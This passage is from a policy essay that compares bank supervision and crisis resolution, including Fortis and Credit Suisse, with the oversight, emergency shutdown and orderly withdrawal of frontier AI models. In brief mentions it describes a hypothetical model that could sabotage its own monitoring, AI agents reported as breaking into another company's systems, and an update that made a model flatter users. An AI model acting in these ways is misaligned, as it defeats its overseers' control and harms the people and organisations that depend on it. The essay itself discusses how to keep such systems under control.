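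But the bank can respond by changing how it operates abroad. Say it would earn €10 million a year from a foreign subsidiary that nobody checks, €6 million from one that a joint supervisor checks closely, and €7 million from a branch. With a joint supervisor in place, the branch becomes more profitable than the subsidiary. As with Icesave, the home country's deposit insurance then covers the foreign depositors, so better monitoring also moves a risk from the host country to the home country. In some cases in the model, the bank decides not to expand abroad.

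These numbers are invented, but AI companies have comparable choices. A developer could let an unrelated company build a hiring tool on its model, and a national authority would then supervise the tool instead of the AI Office. The AI Office would still oversee the model, so the developer would escape less oversight than a bank does. The developer could also keep a model out of the EU.

A deployer has a simpler way to avoid strict supervision, much as risky loans moved to small German banks. If supervision delays a leading model or makes it expensive, a software company can build on a smaller developer's model or on one with published weights. A regulator that judged its success only by the safety of the models it supervised would not notice this shift.

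### How much AI authorities can do

The banking studies compare experienced supervisors with each other. AI authorities are new, and they differ greatly in size and power.

| Authority | Staff or money | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (August 2026), out of more than 125 in the whole office in 2025 | Can demand access, impose fines and restrict a model |
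| National authorities in the EU | Varies widely; many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them | Mainly over finished products |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its earlier name | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |

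The British institute had roughly three times as many technical staff as the EU's evaluation unit, but only the AI Office can compel developers to do anything. The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, had the least money, although most of the leading developers are American.

Bank supervisors have far more resources than the AI Office. The ECB directly supervises 112 banking groups, according to Eurofi's *Diversity of the EU banking sector* (2026), and spends more than €600 million a year on supervision, or over €5 million per group. National authorities also contribute staff. If the AI Office divided all 36 of its evaluators equally among six frontier developers, each developer would get six, as many as METR alone has working with Anthropic. No evaluators would be left for the other companies that received the office's requests for information in August.

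Hiring more people may not be enough to make a supervisor stricter. In the American study, examiners' training and experience were associated with stricter ratings, but the number of examiners was not. An AI authority could remain weak at any size if it hires graduates and loses them to developers after a year. National authorities may do better to train a few people to test the model in one kind of product than to build a small copy of the AI Office.

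### When a regulator oversees only a few companies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this should be expected, because each company has much at stake in a rule while each member of the public has very little. Capture can happen without bribes, since officials may hope for a job in the industry, depend on companies for information, or spend so much time with them that they adopt the companies' view of what is reasonable.

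The evidence on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes examiners lenient is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues used online CVs to measure how many examiners in each state later moved into finance. States where more examiners moved were less lenient, perhaps because banks wanted to hire the best ones. Banning these moves could therefore make it harder to recruit good examiners. But a bank examiner has thousands of potential employers, whereas if five developers employ most of the people who work on frontier models, an evaluator who angers one of them loses a fifth of the job market.

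The comparison with banking supports a central AI regulator least on the question of strictness. The ECB is distant from any one bank partly because it supervises 112 groups from many countries. A central regulator of five AI developers would meet the same few people every week, much as a German supervisor once met the managers of Germany's largest banks, so its relationships with them would resemble a local supervisor's.

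A central regulator's strictness would also depend on its location. An American regulator would oversee companies that much of the country's economy and stock market now depends on, and it might hesitate to be strict with them in a downturn, as state bank examiners did. The EU's AI Office has less at stake in American developers, so the banking record suggests that it would be stricter with them but know less about them. It might find it harder to be as strict with a European developer. During the AI Act negotiations in 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, and the French developer Mistral lobbied against such rules.

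Shared assumptions may be a bigger danger than regulators doing favours for developers. People who move between developers, evaluators and regulators tend to worry about the same things, such as hacking and biological weapons. Those worries are sensible, but an honest regulator who shares them could still overlook the risk that a model will agree with a nurse's mistaken guess.

The ECB's mixed teams may offer a partial remedy, since the German study suggests that foreign members make a team stricter. An AI regulator could rotate its team leaders among developers every few years and borrow staff from medical and banking authorities. Staff on loan from a hospital regulator would have little reason to hope for a job at a frontier developer, and they would worry about different risks.

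### Giving two authorities the same model

Agarwal and colleagues describe an ideal experiment in which a state and a federal examiner assess the same bank at the same time. They had to study examiners taking turns instead. The ideal experiment is possible with AI, because a developer can give two authorities identical copies of a model. In late 2024, the UK and US AI safety institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

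For a fair comparison, two authorities would have to assess each model separately, with the same access, time and scale from 1 to 5, and neither should see the other's score until both had finished. One could be the AI Office and the other a national or sectoral authority. Five developers that each release four important models a year would provide 20 comparisons a year, compared with thousands of inspections in the American study. It might therefore take several years to detect anything but a large difference.

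The scores would show which authority was stricter, but not which was right. Developers could test that by adding known faults to some of the test copies. Suppose ten copies have a fault and ten do not. The central regulator flags nine of the faulty copies but also four sound ones, while the medical authority flags six faulty copies and no sound ones. The medical authority makes four mistakes and the central regulator makes five. The central regulator would still be the better choice if missing a fault could kill patients and a false alarm only delayed a release. Neither should work alone if the medical authority caught the faults that affect nurses and the central regulator caught the rest.

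A rotation would still help officials learn how developers respond. They could draw lots to decide which authority leads the review of each new model, and announce the result two months before release. American banks tidied their accounts before the federal examiners came. If a developer similarly did more safety testing regularly when it expected one of the two authorities, this would show which one it considered stricter.

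## Who can stop a bank or a model, and what happens to those who depend on it

When two authorities score the same model differently, they can spend weeks finding out why. But if a bank is losing deposits by the hour, or a model is breaking into other companies' computers, someone has to act before they settle the disagreement. Financial authorities have planned for such emergencies at banks since 2008, because closing a large bank abruptly can harm many people who had nothing to do with its losses. Shutting off a model overnight could similarly harm a hospital that relies on it for triage.

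### How authorities plan the closure of an international bank

Financial authorities call the orderly handling of a failed bank "resolution". They try to keep its payments and lending going while its investors, rather than taxpayers, bear the losses. For the largest banks, the main tool is a bail-in. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of shareholders' money and €20 billion of bonds issued to absorb losses in a bail-in, and it loses €12 billion. Over a weekend, the authority wipes out the shareholders, cancels €2 billion of the bonds and turns the other €18 billion into new shares. The bondholders now own a bank with €18 billion of capital, and it can open on Monday.

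An international banking group also needs a plan for which authorities step in if it fails. With a "single point of entry", the home authority acts alone on the parent company and the foreign subsidiaries stay open. With "multiple points of entry", several authorities each act on a regional part of the group, and the parts may separate. HSBC, for example, plans for three parts, in Asia, Europe and the United States. The second approach suits a group whose regional businesses already raise their own money, but it would break up a group that shares its funding and computer systems.

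A single point of entry works only if host authorities believe that the parent will support its subsidiaries in their countries. Since promises may not be enough, the largest banks must place loss-absorbing funds in important foreign subsidiaries in advance. Usually the subsidiary sells bonds to its parent, so it has the cash before any trouble starts. If the subsidiary gets into trouble, the host authority can cancel the bonds or turn them into shares, which passes the loss up to the parent. The host may still need the home authority's consent to cancel or convert some of the bonds. The international standard is 75% to 90% of the loss-absorbing funds the subsidiary would need if it stood alone. If a subsidiary with €50 billion of risk-weighted assets would need 18%, or €9 billion, the parent must place between €6.75 billion and €8.1 billion in it.

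The home authority and the main hosts prepare all this in the bank's crisis management group.

### How three governments broke up Fortis

Europe had almost none of these arrangements when Fortis ran out of cash in September 2008. Fortis was a Belgian and Dutch banking and insurance group with a large bank in Luxembourg. A year earlier it had joined two other banks in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and was struggling to pay for its €24 billion share. The Belgian supervisor oversaw the banking group and had worked closely with its Dutch counterpart for years.

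On Sunday 28 September the three governments announced that they would invest €11.2 billion, each in the bank in its own country: €4.7 billion from Belgium, €4 billion from the Netherlands and €2.5 billion from Luxembourg. Customers kept withdrawing money, and the joint rescue lasted five days. On Friday 3 October the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses outright for €16.8 billion. Belgium took over the rest of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell 75% of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. Shareholders challenged the sale in court and delayed it until the following spring.

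The Basel Committee later concluded that the Belgian and Dutch supervisors, despite their long relationship, had assessed the situation and its urgency differently. Depositors lost nothing, and a break-up may have been the best solution available that week. But although the supervisors had exchanged information for years, the governments had no agreement on how to share the cost, and each wanted control of whatever its own taxpayers were paying for.

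### Why Switzerland set aside the plan for Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had a much better plan. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes how FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, prepared it with foreign authorities. FINMA began intensive meetings of their crisis management group in summer 2022. That October, customers withdrew as much as 15 billion francs a day amid rumours about the bank's solvency. Over the next few months FINMA valued the bank twice, shared English translations of its draft orders and brought two more American authorities into the group. It eventually cut the time needed to carry out the plan to five days.

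A second run on Credit Suisse began on Wednesday 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. By Saturday morning the foreign authorities had nearly final documents for a plan under which FINMA would have acted at the parent company and turned more than 50 billion francs of bonds into shares. This would have left Credit Suisse with top-quality capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets. The host authorities told the FSB that they had been ready to support the plan.

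On Sunday the Swiss authorities instead announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse, its main rival, for 3 billion francs in shares. An emergency decree denied shareholders of both banks a vote on the deal. The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered very large loans.

The Swiss authorities feared that a bail-in would unsettle markets already nervous about the American failures. They also doubted that it would restore confidence, because customers were leaving even though Credit Suisse met its capital requirements. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) reported that finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter did not want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank. The FSB could not establish how markets would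 have reacted to a bail-in. Of thirteen large investors interviewed for its review, most had expected one and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank.

According to the FSB, cooperation gave Swiss authorities a plan for Credit Suisse that they could have carried out, and host authorities understood it and knew that a merger was also possible. The bank's foreign businesses kept operating after UBS bought it, and UBS gave up the government guarantee within five months. But because the bank was so large and complex, FINMA, the Swiss regulator, had not planned to transfer all of it to a buyer. American investors held many of the bonds that the plan would have converted into shares, and the American securities regulator could not confirm in advance that the conversion would be exempt from its registration rules. Some affected authorities were outside the group that cooperated on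 the plan. Authorities in Britain, Hong Kong and the EU had to reassure investors after FINMA wiped out 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds while shareholders still received something.

The FSB concluded that its framework was sound, but it was reviewing its own rules in consultation with the authorities involved, so that conclusion deserves some caution. The case shows that a home authority may depart from years of joint preparation on the final weekend. The Swiss choice happened to protect foreign customers too. It was easier than the choice over Fortis because one government was willing to bear the risk and did not have to negotiate with two others over how to share it.

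### Who can stop a model today

No authority has a comparable plan for withdrawing a frontier model, and the powers to order a withdrawal are scattered.

| Who | What they can stop | Main limit in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A general-purpose model on the EU market | It has not yet used this power, and pre-release research may be exempt |
| National authority in the EU | A product that runs on the model, in its own country | It cannot make the developer change the model |
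| US federal government | Foreigners' access to some models, as in June 2026 | Congress has not passed a general power to stop unsafe models |
| American state | Unlawful conduct, usually through a court | California is still only proposing an emergency shutdown power |
| Developer | Any version that it runs or that its hosts run for it | It cannot recall published weights |

Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority that restricts a dangerous product must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the other countries must restrict the product too. This process is sensible for a faulty product that will still be on sale after three months, but it is much too slow for an update that does its damage in a week.

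California Governor Gavin Newsom's November 2026 recommendations include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A shutdown order would achieve little if the developer could not carry it out. APCP (2025), the privacy committee of California's lower house, noted that a draft of the state's frontier law required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to be able to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill, would require that ability and let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI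 cyber incident* (2026).

For now the developer can act fastest, as OpenAI did when it took only days to withdraw an update that made its model flatter users. A developer can also delay training, and Anthropic disclosed in November that it had done so, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Voluntary restraint is useful in an emergency, but a company that is losing customers to a rival has a strong reason to end it early.

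### Blocking a risky model and stopping a dangerous one

Two American proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a model, but at different stages. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, asked for the government to be able to stop or discourage the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines principles for legislation that go further. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says the government should also be able to block training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

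Three members of the House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would create what Sara Jacobs, one of the three, called "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors had not yet published the bill's text.

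If early tests suggest that a half-trained model will be able to sabotage its own monitoring, Amodei's power could halt the training, but the danger might not count as immediate under the SAFE AI Act until the model acted. If agents are already breaking into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, an emergency order could stop them that day, while an administrative process might still be collecting evidence when the attack ended. The two powers would therefore work better together than alone.

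Both depend on someone's judgement of the danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, points out that "serious and immediate danger" is a matter of judgement, not measurement, and that the published summaries do not explain what evidence would meet the standard. Lifland thinks disputed decisions about blocking are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather give the power to the government than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

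The Policy Gradients newsletter explains that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then seek a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so a developer would not receive conflicting orders from two departments.

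None of these emergency powers seems likely to cover the hypothetical update that makes a model agree with nurses. Amodei's wording might cover it if an official considered the risk to patients unacceptable.

### When stopping does more harm than the fault

The invented triage tool also shows why an authority might hesitate to switch off a faulty tool. In the earlier figures, 200 hospitals treat 100,000 emergency patients a month. The tool normally gives 1,000 of them a dangerously low score, and the faulty update raises this to 1,400. If nurses working without the tool would make the same mistake with 2,000 patients, switching it off would add 600 errors a month, while restoring the old version would prevent 400. If the faulty version made 3,000 errors, switching it off would be better than leaving it on, but restoring the old version would still be best.

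An authority whose only power is to prohibit a product might therefore do more harm than good. It needs to know what the hospital would use instead, and how well that would work can change over time. Nurses who have relied on the tool for three years may be slower and less accurate without it than they were before they started using it. The German bank could more easily do without its loan assistant, because most borrowers can wait a few days for an answer. It could not wait that long to replace a model that screens card payments for fraud.

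Restoring an old version is not always possible. The developer may have retired it, or every version may be dangerous, for example because hackers have found a way to control them all.

### Whether one country can stop a model alone

A developer that deals with users directly can usually refuse those in one country, although some users will disguise their location. This is harder when the developer reaches users through another company. If the software company behind the triage tool serves French and Belgian hospitals through one account, the developer may not be able to tell their requests apart. To stop serving the French hospitals, it can cut off the account, which also stops the tool in Belgium, or rely on the software company to block only the French ones.

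A correction to a shared model reaches everyone who uses that version, and a halt to training cannot be limited to one country. If the US government stops a training run in Texas, French hospitals will not get the improved model either, whatever the French authorities think of the risk. Once a model's weights are public, however, an authority can act only against the companies that run it.

So a country's legal freedom to stop a model may be worth less than it seems, and its neighbours may have good reason to want a say in the decision. If a Belgian medical authority learned of the French order only when Belgian hospitals lost the tool, it would be in much the same position as the authorities outside Credit Suisse's crisis management group.

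### How dependent users are on one model

Before ordering the withdrawal of a model, an authority would want to know how many organisations this would affect. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published direct and approximate indicators that authorities can use to monitor AI in finance. It also studied reliance on a few AI suppliers and identified three sources of vulnerability: criticality, concentration and substitutability (FSB, 2025).

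Criticality is how much depends on the supplier's service. A regulator could measure it for a bank by counting the essential activities that would stop within a day if the model became unavailable. Concentration is how many firms depend on the same supplier, and it is easy to underestimate because firms may share a supplier indirectly. Suppose 100 banks buy loan assistants from eight software companies, none of which serves more than 15 banks. If six of those companies, which together serve 80 banks, have built on the same frontier model, withdrawing that model would disable the assistant at all 80.

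Substitutability is how easily a firm can replace a supplier. A bank might report, and a test might confirm, that it could switch to another developer's model within a week. But if 80 banks tried to switch in the same week, that developer might not have enough computing capacity for all of them. Regulators would have to add up the banks' plans to notice this, much as they add up risks across a banking group.

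The FSB warned that dependence on outside suppliers is particularly hard to monitor because data are limited and suppliers are not transparent, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The FSB's indicators also cover only finance, so health authorities would need to gather their own data, and somebody would have to combine the two sets.

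### What a continuity plan for a model would contain

EU financial firms must already have exit strategies for technology suppliers that support their critical or important functions. A plan for withdrawing a model would have to connect these strategies with plans at the developer and at organisations outside finance, such as hospitals. No single organisation could write the whole plan, because a hospital doesn't know how the developer would restore an old version and the developer doesn't know how the hospital would manage without the model.

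| Part of the plan | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| A way to stop each version, by product and by country where possible | Developer and cloud host |
| An earlier version, ready to run and tested for known dangers | Developer, with a copy at the cloud host |
| A tested alternative model, and a list of what would have to change | Software company |
| A manual procedure, with enough trained staff to use it | Hospital or bank |
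| A check that the manual procedure and the alternative work | Sectoral authority |
| A map of important uses in every country, and the order in which to stop them | Lead authority, shared with hosts |

The earlier version of the model is the nearest equivalent to the funds that banks place with their subsidiaries. A promise to restore it would be worth little if the developer had gone bankrupt or its home government had forbidden the service. If the cloud host already had a copy and a legal duty to run it for, say, 90 days, French hospitals would have time to switch to another system. The French authority should be able to activate that duty itself. The copy would need strong protection against theft, and the lead authority would need the right to veto its use if the old version were also dangerous.

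Hospitals would also have to practise working without the tool. A department could do this for one shift every three months, with extra staff present, and compare its errors with those of an ordinary shift. This costs money and may put a few patients at slightly higher risk, so hospitals will be tempted to keep a manual procedure on file without practising it. The sectoral authority is best placed to prevent that, because it already inspects hospitals or their suppliers.

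### A joint withdrawal exercise

After the Credit Suisse crisis, the FSB recommended that authorities keep testing how they make and carry out decisions, at home and across borders. AI authorities could do this with a test copy of a model, run alongside the real one in several hospitals and banks. At an unannounced time, the French authority would order the developer to withdraw the copy in France only. Observers would time how long the copy took to stop, note whether it also stopped in Belgium or Germany, and count the errors hospital staff made on old cases after switching to their fallback. A few weeks later, the lead authority would order a worldwide withdrawal of the copy.

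The senior officials and ministers who would make the decision in a real crisis should take part in the rehearsal. Swiss officials had prepared the bail-in thoroughly, but rehearsing its mechanics would not have revealed that their government would prefer a merger. The organisers could therefore have the developer offer a tempting alternative halfway through, such as a new filter that it says will fix the problem by morning. This would show whether the authorities keep to their plan and, if not, whether they tell the other countries before changing it.

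The authorities should publish the times, the error rates and the failures, leaving out only what would help an attacker. If France could stop the model without disturbing its neighbours, and French hospitals coped, there would be little reason to require France to get permission. If the French order also shut down a German bank's loan assistant, countries would need to agree on such orders beforehand, which would strengthen the case for a lead authority with a duty to consult them. If the hospitals could not manage for even a day, the medical authorities would have to fix that first, because a minister who knows that patients will suffer without the model is unlikely to order it switched off.
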